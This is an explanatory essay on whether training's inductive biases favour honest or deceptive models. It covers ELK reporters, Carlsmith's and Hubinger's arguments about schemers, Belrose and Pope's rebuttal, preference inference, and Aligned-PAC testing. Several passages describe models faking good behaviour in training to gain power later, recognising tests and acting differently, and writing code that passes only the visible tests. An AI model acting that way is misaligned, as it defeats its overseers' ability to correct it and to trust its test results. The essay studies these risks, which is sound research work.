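A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator over the human simulator only if the predictor's concepts are close enough to human ones. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world, which has a fixed size. The direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, but that dictionary grows as the predictor's concepts move away from ours. Translating "how many people are in the room?" is fairly easy if the predictor represents the room as solid objects, but the translation is much longer if it represents the room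 as atoms or fields. If the human model takes a billion bits to describe, the penalty favours a translator of 100 million bits and counts against one of ten billion.

The next proposal penalises computation time. To answer a question, the human simulator has to draw inferences through its whole model of a person's beliefs, while the direct translator may be able to reuse results that the predictor has already computed. But the training questions may be easy. If the simulator can answer them all with a fixed amount of work, a large enough predictor again makes translation slower. Very hard questions don't necessarily help. Neither reporter can read an encrypted message, for example, so asking about one doesn't distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues thought that this counterexample left more hope than the first, because a well-chosen data set might give the translator a lasting speed advantage.

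They also considered three less obvious penalties.

| What the designers penalise | Why this might favour the direct translator | How a bad reporter could avoid the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Using results that the predictor computes late | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the whole video | If a thief disables the camera first and steals later, the predictor can tell what people will believe before it can tell what happens |
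| Working with many different predictors | A dictionary fits only one predictor, while the simulator needs only the video | The simulator memorises its own predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator treats each case separately | The simulator learns to keep its stories consistent |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another trick that defeats several later proposals. A reporter can use the predictor's internal state only as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video.

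These counterexamples describe failures that are possible, not necessarily likely, because Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the predictor reasons. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%. The counterexamples do show that neither a preference for simplicity nor one for speed inherently favours a truthful reporter. They favour whichever reporter is simpler or faster, respectively, and that depends on how different the predictor's concepts are from ours.

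### Good behaviour with another goal behind it

A human simulator need not have goals of its own, but *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers models that do. Its *schemers* understand how their training works and perform well in it to gain power later, for example by preventing the training from changing their goals. Other researchers call this deceptive alignment. Carlsmith put the probability that ordinary training would produce a schemer at about 25%, given a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human level and understands its situation.

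The *counting argument* holds that, other things equal, training should produce a schemer, because many more goals lead to good performance through scheming than without it. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. If the model performs well without scheming, its goal must be gold coins, something that closely accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer's goal can be paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it extends far enough into the future to make power useful.

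Carlsmith does not accept this inference as it stands, because it assumes that all models that perform well are equally likely. He gives the example of Bob, whose area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he will probably still go to a Mexican restaurant. Training also selects very strongly. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of gradient descent only halved the possibilities. A hundred steps, far fewer than in a large training run, would then offset the ratio, provided that something in training favoured the non-schemer.

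Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version of the counting argument, though he calls it hazy and unprincipled. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it. Counting arguments always carry a condition like this, as *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes explicit, and most of the dispute is about whether anyone has a good enough reason to disregard the count.

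The argument also assumes that scheming works. Carlsmith has doubts about this too, because training may keep changing a model's goals even while the model performs well to protect them.

### How much simpler is a schemer's goal?

According to the *simplicity argument*, a preference for simplicity in training favours schemers. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so training can select the simplest one. A model that behaves well without scheming needs a more specific goal, which may be complicated.

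Carlsmith thinks a schemer's simpler goal probably saves very few parameters. Any capable model, including a schemer, needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand its training. To have a goal, it then needs only a *pointer*, something in the model that amounts to "pursue that" and picks out a concept it already has. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, an efficient code can identify an average one in at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a non-schemer's goal would need at most about 50 more parameters than a schemer's, in a network that may have a trillion.

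But whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how simplicity affects training. It is a negligible share of the network's capacity. Under a prior of 2⁻ᴸ, however, 50 extra bits make a goal about 10¹⁵ times less probable, and data that fit both goals do not change that ratio. Carlsmith mainly has capacity in mind, since he finds it most plausible that simple algorithms help by freeing parameters for other uses. He is discussing Evan Hubinger's version of the simplicity argument, which he understands to mean that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity, and he doesn't take that claim for granted.

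Under the strong preference for simplicity that Hubinger describes, a model trained to collect gold coins should end up with the goal "maximise hydrogen" if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal, even though hydrogen played no part in its training. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, and the usual stories about schemers involve goals with some connection to what training rewarded. But if concepts that matter in training are easier to turn into goals, that also favours the intended goal.

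A training preference for speed counts against schemers, because a schemer has to work out that good performance serves its long-term goal and keep checking for opportunities to act on that goal. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs any advantage schemers get from having simpler goals, and suggests that developers could increase the disadvantage by putting models under more time pressure. He also admits that it might be too small to affect the outcome. That seems quite likely for a model that already reasons at length about each task, and developers who want capable models will be reluctant to cut that reasoning short.

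### Does the order of learning matter?

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Hubinger assumes that training will eventually be varied enough to teach a model exactly what its designers want. For example, moving the coin around teaches a game-playing agent that the coin is the goal. But a deceptive model also understands what the designers want and acts on it throughout training, so more varied data doesn't expose it. Inductive bias then determines which kind of model emerges, and Hubinger considers two accounts of how that bias might work.

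With *low path dependence*, similar training runs reach essentially the same simple solution, whatever happens along the way. Hubinger's evidence for this includes grokking, in which the network eventually settles on an exact algorithm, and work by Mingard and colleagues, in which gradient descent reached particular solutions about as often as random sampling of weights did. If training works like this, he expects the preference for simplicity to favour deceptive models, for the reasons that Carlsmith doubts.

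With *high path dependence*, the result depends on what the model learns first. When researchers fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data, some generalised in very different ways. In this case, Hubinger expected a model to learn a rough substitute for the intended goal early on. Once the model understood its training, gradient descent could either replace the substitute with an accurate pointer to what the designers want or extend it into a long-term goal, which would give the model a strategic reason to behave well. Hubinger thought the second change was easier to make. He thought low path dependence was slightly more likely, but expected deception by default in either case.

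His story for high path dependence requires the model to acquire a goal before it understands the intended one well. That reasonably describes an agent that starts from random weights and learns a game, but a pretrained language model has been trained on a great deal of text about human goals and norms before anyone trains it to pursue anything. Wheaton assumes this kind of training in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, with pretraining followed by training to follow directions within ethical limits. If the model already has the intended concept when it starts to acquire goals, gradient descent can use that concept immediately, and the model may never have a substitute goal to protect.

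The two accounts also have different implications for developers. According to *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, high path dependence means that features a model learns early can make later ones unnecessary, so early interventions could shape the final model. Low path dependence makes early interventions less useful, but small differences between laboratories' training methods should then not greatly affect how aligned their models are.

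### Does counting prove too much?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new cases than fit it and generalise, because generalising requires a fairly specific function and fitting the training data leaves the outputs on new cases unconstrained. By this reasoning, training should produce networks that fail on new cases. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Each problem has 19,999 possible answers, and the share of fitting functions that get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard software to calculate. Yet the network generalised to problems it had not seen.

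Some solutions fit the training data but generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite work in which Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on training data but no better than chance on new data. These networks usually had weights close to those that ordinary training finds.

Ebtekar and colleagues' counting result implies that a learner without preferences could not generalise, but neural networks clearly do. This is a decisive objection to the strict counting argument, which Carlsmith had already declined to rely on.

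Belrose and Pope also deny that training fills a separate "goal slot" from a list of possible goals. They think a network learns many habits suited to different contexts, and that people describe goals to summarise the resulting behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, according to a classifier trained on past cases. With more plans to choose from, it would probably find one that exploits the classifier's flaws, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room instead of operating. They see no reason why it would choose a plan to blackmail the administrators. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

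Readers of the essay replied that the count should weight each goal by its simplicity. A weighted count predicts that networks learn to add, because networks favour simple functions and few simple rules fit a set of addition problems. But it could still predict schemers, because a model that can scheme can satisfy its training with any long-term goal, including a very simple one. Another reader objected that such arguments would rule out most of the successes of machine learning, and pointed to the CoinRun agent, which learned to seek coins once the coin had been moved in a small percentage of levels. The answer was that such an agent could not have schemed.

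The addition example doesn't refute the weighted version, but nobody can calculate the weights, so that version doesn't justify a high probability of scheming either. Belrose and Pope's very low estimate has a similar weakness, because their evidence that networks generalise well comes from tests on which a schemer would also choose to do well.

They do offer direct reasons to think that networks are biased against scheming. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must suddenly behave differently when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This may make scheming harder to learn, but doesn't rule it out. Dubiński and colleagues' models with hidden triggers learned to change their behaviour in this way, although they were trained on examples of the bad behaviour and a schemer would not be.

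### A short pointer to human values

Carlsmith's reasoning about pointers also supports the optimists. If a pretrained model already represents honesty, fine-tuning only has to make that concept guide the model's behaviour. Carlsmith estimates that a concept like honesty takes up at most about a million parameters in a trillion-parameter model. The model needs those parameters anyway to predict what people write.

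John Wentworth's idea of *natural abstractions* gives a reason to expect a model to have the right concepts. Certain ways of summarising the world are useful to almost any learner, so different learners should arrive at many of the same ones. For example, a learner that knows something is a tree can predict a lot about its shape, its growth and what it will do in a storm. If human values are also a natural abstraction, a model trained only to predict text might learn what they are, and modest fine-tuning could then direct the model towards them. People call this hope "alignment by default".

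The idea fits Liu and colleagues' finding that different language models organise values in similar ways, although similar training text could also explain this. Christiano and colleagues were less confident that a model's concepts would match ours. They could recognise only some of the structure inside large language models, and thought models might become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities.

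Even if a model's concepts match human ones, demonstrations that fit human values can also fit similar concepts. A model that has learned from people's writing also represents what people approve of, what sounds ethical, and what an evaluator is likely to reward. Carlsmith sees no clear reason why pointing to a complicated concept should add more complexity than pointing to a simple one. If he is right, schemers lose most of the advantage they get from having simple goals, but a preference for simplicity also doesn't favour honesty over seeking approval.

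The same problem affects the vault example. Christiano and colleagues hoped to penalise the human simulator because it has to contain a model of human reasoning. But a language model already contains something like one, so a reporter attached to it could report what people would believe as easily as what is true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to look for patterns that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false. A probe is too small to simulate a person, but it could still pick up the model's representation of what people believe.

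Mistakes by evaluators add to the problem. Suppose the intended goal starts with a 50-bit advantage over "what gets approved", which is prior odds of about 10¹⁵ to one. If each mistaken verdict multiplies the odds in favour of approval by nine, as with the noisy clerks, sixteen mistakes are enough to overcome that advantage. A short pointer therefore makes the intended values easy to reach, but something in training must still favour them over neighbouring values.

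### Evidence on the points of disagreement

Carlsmith's estimate of 25% is far from Belrose and Pope's 0.1%, but both sides reject the idea that training results in a random pick from the goals that fit. Hubinger (2019), in *Inductive biases stick around*, argues that simplicity will still matter as models grow, because a larger model has more ways to fit the same data and training must still result in one of them. In a comment on that post, John Maxwell points out that people use "simple" both for smooth functions and for short descriptions. A wave that jumps regularly between two levels has a short description but isn't smooth. The two sides disagree partly about what "simple" means. Belrose and Pope's point about sudden changes of behaviour concerns smoothness, while the simplicity argument for schemers concerns the length of a goal's description. Both could be correct, and the outcome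 would depend on which preference is stronger.

Recent experiments give little support to intuitions about which goals are simple. Mingard and colleagues (2025) measured the preference for simplicity in networks that had no goals. Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a more relevant case and found that the written descriptions of two values poorly predict whether a model will acquire them together. A goal that takes two words to state in English, such as "maximise hydrogen", may therefore be far from the simplest for a network to adopt.

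The sides also disagree on how much pretraining determines which goal a model learns. The optimists have the better evidence that its influence can be large. After ambiguous demonstrations, Baines and colleagues' model resolved about nine in ten conflicts between two rules in favour of whichever rule its earlier documents had supported. Gradient descent itself therefore seems to have favoured neither rule strongly. But the result also means that pretraining on the wrong text can favour the wrong goal just as strongly, and neither rule in the experiment required the model to deceive anyone.

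The evidence on path dependence is mixed. Brown and Young's maze agents often kept their earlier goals, but the order of training explained little of the overall variation. The timing of documents mattered a great deal in Minder and colleagues' experiments but hardly at all in those of Tice and colleagues. Path dependence may well vary with the behaviour, in which case neither of Hubinger's accounts will hold for a whole model.

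A newer approach tries to predict motivations from selection. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* asks which patterns of thought would lead a model to act in ways that cause training to keep those patterns. There are at least three kinds:

- **Fitness-seekers** want reward, or influence after training, for its own sake.
- **Schemers** want the same influence as a means to some long-term goal.
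- **Kludges** are collections of narrower aims that happened to score well, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the visible tests.

In the ideal case, all three behave identically in training, so we can't tell from selection alone which one a model has. The answer also depends on prior preferences. Mishra and colleagues' models are a small-scale example. After training on the same reward, some always chose option A while others still solved the problems. The selection model also leaves out changes that come from a model's reflection on its own aims, though the selection model's author thinks such reflection might turn out to be the main influence on those aims.

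Researchers therefore need evidence from situations in which the candidate motives lead to different actions. *From personas to intentions* criticises most existing methods for not looking for such evidence, and says that training could improve a model's test results without changing its underlying motives. For example, if a model cheats on coding tasks because it wants reward, it should also exploit unfamiliar ways of getting reward. If it has only learned a few tricks that worked in training, it probably won't. A schemer is the hardest case to test, because it might recognise the test and behave as its developers hope.

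## What a bias cannot supply without stated values

A well-chosen test may reveal a model's motives, but no test of behaviour alone can settle what a person values, because explanations that attribute different values to the person can predict the same actions in every situation. This is a problem for developers who cannot write down the values they want a system to have and hope it will infer them from what people do. The usual method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, looks for the reward function that a person's actions seem to serve. But people make systematic mistakes, so the system has to infer both their values and their mistakes at once.

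Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent's behaviour alone is not enough to separate what it wants from its mistakes, and argued that favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

### Salad at lunch, cake at midnight

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair, a reward and a planner. The *reward* R scores every action in every situation. The *planner* p turns a reward into a *policy*, which is a choice of action in each situation, so the planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy.

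Suppose Ana always chooses salad at lunch and cake at midnight. The table lists four pairs that fit these choices, and what a helpful robot would serve her under each.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward | Robot serves at lunch | Robot serves at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks what she wants most | Salad at lunch, cake at midnight | Salad | Cake |
| Perverse | Picks what she wants least | Cake at lunch, salad at midnight | Cake | Salad |
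| Fixed habit | Ignores what she wants | None | Anything | Anything |
| Tempted | Picks what she wants at lunch, gives in to temptation at midnight | Salad at both meals | Salad | Salad |

The perverse explanation reverses both parts of the rational one, and the two reversals cancel out. Many people would guess that Ana is tempted, but they would be relying on what they know about diets and late nights, not on her choices. Watching her for longer can't help, because all four explanations will always predict the same choices. The proof already assumes that the system knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't settle it either, because her answer is another action that a perverse planner could produce.

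If we leave out the empty reward and let a reward specify only which dish is better at each meal, there are four possible rewards and four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each reward, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners and 1,024 planner-reward pairs. Only 256 of these pairs fit Ana's behaviour, 64 for each reward. A learner that started with equal weight on every pair would still give each reward a probability of one quarter, so it would learn nothing about what Ana wants even from complete knowledge of what she does.

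This resembles the no-free-lunch theorem, and Armstrong and Mindermann draw a similar conclusion from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the robot does, its shortfall under some reward that fits the person's behaviour is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity barely narrows the choice

Learners usually escape no-free-lunch results by preferring simple rules. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Suppose the shortest program for any fitting pair has *K* bits. One further instruction applies the planner to the reward, which produces the policy π. A few more turn π into any of three unwanted pairs:

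- a planner that follows π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative

If the extra instructions take at most *c* bits, each unwanted pair has at most *K* + *c* bits. No fitting pair has fewer than *K*, so the unwanted pairs are among the simplest that fit. A similar step reverses any pair, and because "maximise" and "minimise" are equally short commands, a preference for simplicity hardly distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite.

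The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short to write. Someone could design a language that encodes the intended pair as a single symbol, but they would need to know the pair beforehand.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. A penalty on running time barely penalises the fixed-habit pair, because following π and ignoring the reward takes hardly longer than following π. It also barely penalises the other two unwanted pairs if planners can read a reward's program code. Penalising only the planner or only the reward fails because each unwanted pair has one trivial part.

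Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that the intended pair is more complex than the unwanted ones. A reasonable pair has to record how far each choice departs from what the person wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of those buyers would need the size of the effect for each product, while under the fixed-habit account nothing is a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. For example, American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

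### Does the argument prove too much?

Critics have focused on the conjecture, arguing that the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour may be to simulate someone with the intended wants and failings. Every unwanted pair would then contain that simulation plus a few extra instructions, so a strict preference for simplicity would pick the intended pair. They add that the same construction would undermine physics, because a physicist could replace the laws of nature with a law that does nothing and a list of everything that ever happens. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

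*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice, because either can be used to make those predictions. Explanations of a person are not interchangeable in this way, since the robot that models Ana as rational and the one that models her as perverse predict the same choices but serve her opposite meals. The two cases are more alike than this contrast suggests, because physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and a list of actual events can't answer that.

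The critics are right that the proof does not show that simplicity favours the wrong pair. But their alternative is fragile, because the intended pair would be simpler by a few bits at most, and no observation could widen that gap. Their alternative also requires human behaviour to come from something that divides neatly into wants and a method of pursuing them. If a brain has many interacting parts instead, somebody has to make a value judgement about which parts a helper should serve and which it should correct for.

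Observing a person's reasoning as well as their actions might help to identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money and be judging the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging from his confidence that he has an even stronger hand. Her action is the same either way, but her reasoning would show which explanation is right. However, an observer would first have to know which activity in Alice's brain represents Bob's chances, and that interpretation also needs assumptions.

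### Assumptions that people have added

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or what counts as rational, which no amount of observation can supply. They infer that humans share some of these assumptions, because people routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested several such assumptions on simulated people whose preferences they knew. These people moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares had a positive or negative value. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also had a noisy version. A neural network had to learn from 8,000 demonstrations how the simulated people planned and what they wanted.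 The researchers scored it by planning optimally for the rewards it had inferred, then measuring the true reward that plan earned as a share of the maximum possible.

| What the method assumed about the demonstrator | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Plans well, with random noise | 79.7% |
| Plans the same way in similar tasks | 2.6% |
| The same, and plans nearly perfectly | 86.4% |
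| The same way in similar tasks, with known wants in 7,000 of the 8,000 cases | 89.5% |

Shah and colleagues first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then trained it on the demonstrations, so that it started from an assumption of near-perfect planning but could depart from it. Without the initial training, the network inferred almost worthless rewards but predicted actions better. When the walls moved and the demonstrator was a perfect planner, it predicted 72.4% of actions, compared with 63.6% for the network that had the initial training. A developer who chose between the two networks by their predictions would therefore have chosen the one that had learned almost nothing useful about what the demonstrator wanted.

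Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed. Learning a model of the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but a neural network plans only approximately. For perfect planners, replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the score from about 87% to 98%, a larger gain than learning the biases had brought in many cases. Every learned version also assumed that people plan the same way across tasks, which may not be true of real people.

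A less demanding option is to label a few examples. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, suggests statements such as "people are at least weakly rational", or that a particular known bias is a bias. In his optimistic scenario, a handful of these would be enough for a system to read psychology papers and novels as evidence about wants, rather than just as more human behaviour to predict. In his pessimistic scenario, wants and biases share so many mechanisms in the brain that the labels don't generalise, and the system makes large errors on cases they don't cover. He stresses that more intelligence would not fix this, just as it doesn't make up for ambiguous labels in sorting pictures.

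In a comment on that post, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone who eats cake at midnight may disapprove of it the next day. If her wants stayed the same, the difference must come from bias. Martin expects this comparison to reduce the number of labels needed, but not to zero. It also works only where bias affects actions and approval differently, and someone still has to say whether her action or her approval is closer to what she wants.

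Large language models may already have learned many of these shared assumptions from human writing, which would explain why they can usually tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. But the assumptions would then be part of the model's prior without anyone having stated them, so people who disagree with them would have no explicit statement to challenge.

### Bias and explicit specification compared

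Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) observe in *Alignment via Generalization* that many people roll slowly through stop signs, although the law requires a full stop. A car that learns by imitation could pick up either habit, depending on the data and its inductive bias. The alternative is to write down the intended value, which is easy to state in this case as "stop completely at stop signs".

| | Left to inductive bias | Written down |
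|---|---|---|
| Can people read and contest it? | Only after tests reveal what the car does | Yes, before anybody builds the car |
| Can developers revise it? | By changing the data or the training, with possible side effects | By editing the text, though a trained car must then learn the new version |
| Does it cover unforeseen cases? | The car does something in every case, wanted or not | Only as far as the wording reaches |
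| How can people detect a violation? | They first have to agree on what they wanted | They check whether the car's speed reached zero |

A written value probably helps most in detecting violations, because without a stated intention there is no basis for distinguishing an unwelcome generalisation from a welcome one. When Langosco and colleagues' game-playing agent ran past the coin, they could call this a failure only because they had specified a reward for the coin. Somebody who saw only the agent's training levels and later behaviour could reasonably have concluded that it was behaving as intended.

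Written values have a weaker advantage in revision. When a program outside the learned part enforces a rule, as a shield does, a new rule applies as soon as somebody installs it. A model spec works mostly through training, so editing it changes nothing until the developers retrain the model. Retraining can also shift values they did not mean to change, as Liu and colleagues found.

People who read the document also learn what the developers want, which may differ from what the system will do. Baines and colleagues' model could still discuss its charter after it had largely stopped following it. People can contest the document, but they need separate evidence of what the model will do.

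Inductive bias has a clear advantage in cases that nobody foresaw. For example, the rule about stop signs doesn't cover a police officer waving cars through a junction, but a car that has learned from millions of human drivers may well follow the officer's signal.

### Written values are finite too

Even the rule "stop completely at stop signs" leaves many cases open. A lorry may be carrying a stop sign to a building site, or a road crew may have put a bag over one. Whether a self-driving car stops depends on what it has learned to classify as a stop sign, so the inductive bias that the rule was meant to replace still determines how the rule applies. The developers could add a clause about signs on lorries, but the car has also learned what counts as a lorry from examples. Goodman's riddle about "green" and "grue" therefore applies to the words in a rule as well as to patterns in data.

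A reward function or a set of tests has the same limit. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a model that optimises code and passes all its developers' tests, but leaves a subtle bug on an input the tests don't cover. An incomplete criterion is enough to cause this failure, even if the model isn't deceiving anybody.

Explaining the reasons behind rules seems to help models apply them, but the explanations are finite text that a model has to interpret. A specification therefore settles the cases it clearly covers and leaves the others to the learner's bias. Developers could measure how well the specification and the bias together produce the intended behaviour by writing many requirements, training a system on some of them, and testing it on the rest. Reading the specification or measuring fit to the training data would not show this.

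### Testing on requirements held back

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua formalise this idea as *Aligned-PAC learning*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". An ordinary PAC guarantee limits the chance that a learned rule has a high error on new examples, under one measure of success. Aligned-PAC learning also concerns new measures of success.

In this framework, a requirement has three parts:

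- a loss ℓ, which scores each piece of behaviour, with lower scores being better
- a distribution *D* of situations in which the requirement matters
- a threshold τ, the highest average loss that is acceptable

The designers also need a population *T* of requirements that together represent what they want. They aim for a system that fails as few of these as possible, so they try to minimise the probability that a requirement drawn from *T* has an average loss above its threshold.

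Setting a separate threshold for each requirement stops a system from making up for a serious failure with small improvements elsewhere. Suppose a car learns to predict human driving, and one moment in 10,000 involves a hazard. A model that gives a 50% probability to hitting the hazard has a loss of about 0.69 at that moment (−ln 0.5), which adds only 0.00007 to its average loss. If the same model lowers its loss by 0.01 on wide, empty roads, it looks much better overall than a safer rival. With separate thresholds, the model gets no further credit on empty roads once it meets the threshold there, and it still fails the hazard requirement.

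To test a finished system, the designers draw fresh requirements from *T* and fresh examples for each. They accept the system only if its average loss on the examples is within the threshold every time. Let γ be a margin, so that only failures by more than γ count. Let ε be the largest share of such failures that the designers will tolerate, and δ the largest acceptable chance of passing a system that exceeds it. With losses between 0 and 1, these numbers suffice, rounded up:

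examples per requirement = ln 2 / (2γ²)

requirements = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε

For ε = δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the first formula gives 34.7 and the second 119.8. The designers therefore need 120 fresh requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples, and the system has to pass all 120 requirements.

The formulas work because the test doesn't have to catch every failure. If a system exceeds a requirement's threshold by more than 0.1, testing it on 35 examples detects this at least half of the time. If it exceeds the threshold by that much on more than 5% of requirements, testing a randomly drawn requirement has at least a 2.5% chance of detecting such a failure. The chance that 120 such tests all miss one is then below 5%. The calculation doesn't depend on the size or design of the network, so it avoids the problem that made the finite-class bound useless for large models.

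### What a pass means

Passing does not make a system 95% likely to be good. Suppose 990 of 1,000 candidate systems fail too many requirements. Up to about 50 of them could pass by luck, outnumbering the ten good ones. Good systems can also fail. If a system's true loss is exactly at a threshold, its loss measured on 35 examples may exceed that threshold by chance, so its true loss needs to be somewhat below the threshold for it to pass 120 times in a row.

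The margin in this example is also too wide for anything dangerous. If a car is required to run no more than 2% of red lights, one that runs 3% would have about a one-in-three chance of getting through 35 lights without a violation, and it would count as a failure under the certificate only if it ran more than 12%. Reducing the margin to 0.01 raises the number of examples per requirement to 3,466 and the total to 415,920.

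A sample can also miss rare requirements. If a requirement makes up 1% of the population, 120 draws will miss it about 30% of the time. Designers can give a serious requirement more weight in *T*, even if the situation rarely comes up on the road, but they have to know that it is serious.

The guarantee holds only if the designers draw the requirements independently from a population that represents their intentions, and fix the system before the test. If they repair a system that failed, the same 120 requirements no longer provide an independent test of it. The examples must also resemble the situations in which people will use the system. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them violates this condition without failing any requirement.

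The hardest of these conditions to meet is that *T* represents what the designers want. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a system can't learn what they want from observation, so the population of requirements is itself a normative assumption. But people can at least read it, so a critic can object to a requirement, a threshold or a gap in the list much more easily than to the assumptions inside a model's prior.

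### What remains open

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua can certify a system that does well on unseen requirements, but they can't yet say how to produce one. They do give a training method, which starts by weighting all training requirements equally, trains a model, puts more weight on the requirements the model meets worst, and repeats. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random for each task. They prove that this system meets all of its training requirements if each round of training comes close enough to the best possible result and if a single model could meet every requirement by some margin. Moral requirements often conflict, so the second condition may fail for the values developers find hardest to specify.

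The proof covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when success on those requirements extends to others, and they expect the answer to depend on the class of models, the requirements and the learning algorithm. This is the problem of inductive bias again, applied to whole requirements instead of single examples. A car that meets requirements about stop signs and red lights could still treat a level crossing in many ways, and its bias will favour one of them. Testing the car on requirements held back from training can reveal a bad choice but can't prevent it.

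They also leave open how to build the population of requirements. A long list of near-duplicates could miss whole areas of what people care about. An AI system could propose requirements from a description of the intended behaviour and search for missing ones, but they warn that it might share blind spots with the learner. If both had picked up the same mistaken idea of honesty from the same text, the new requirements would repeat the mistake and the learner would pass them.
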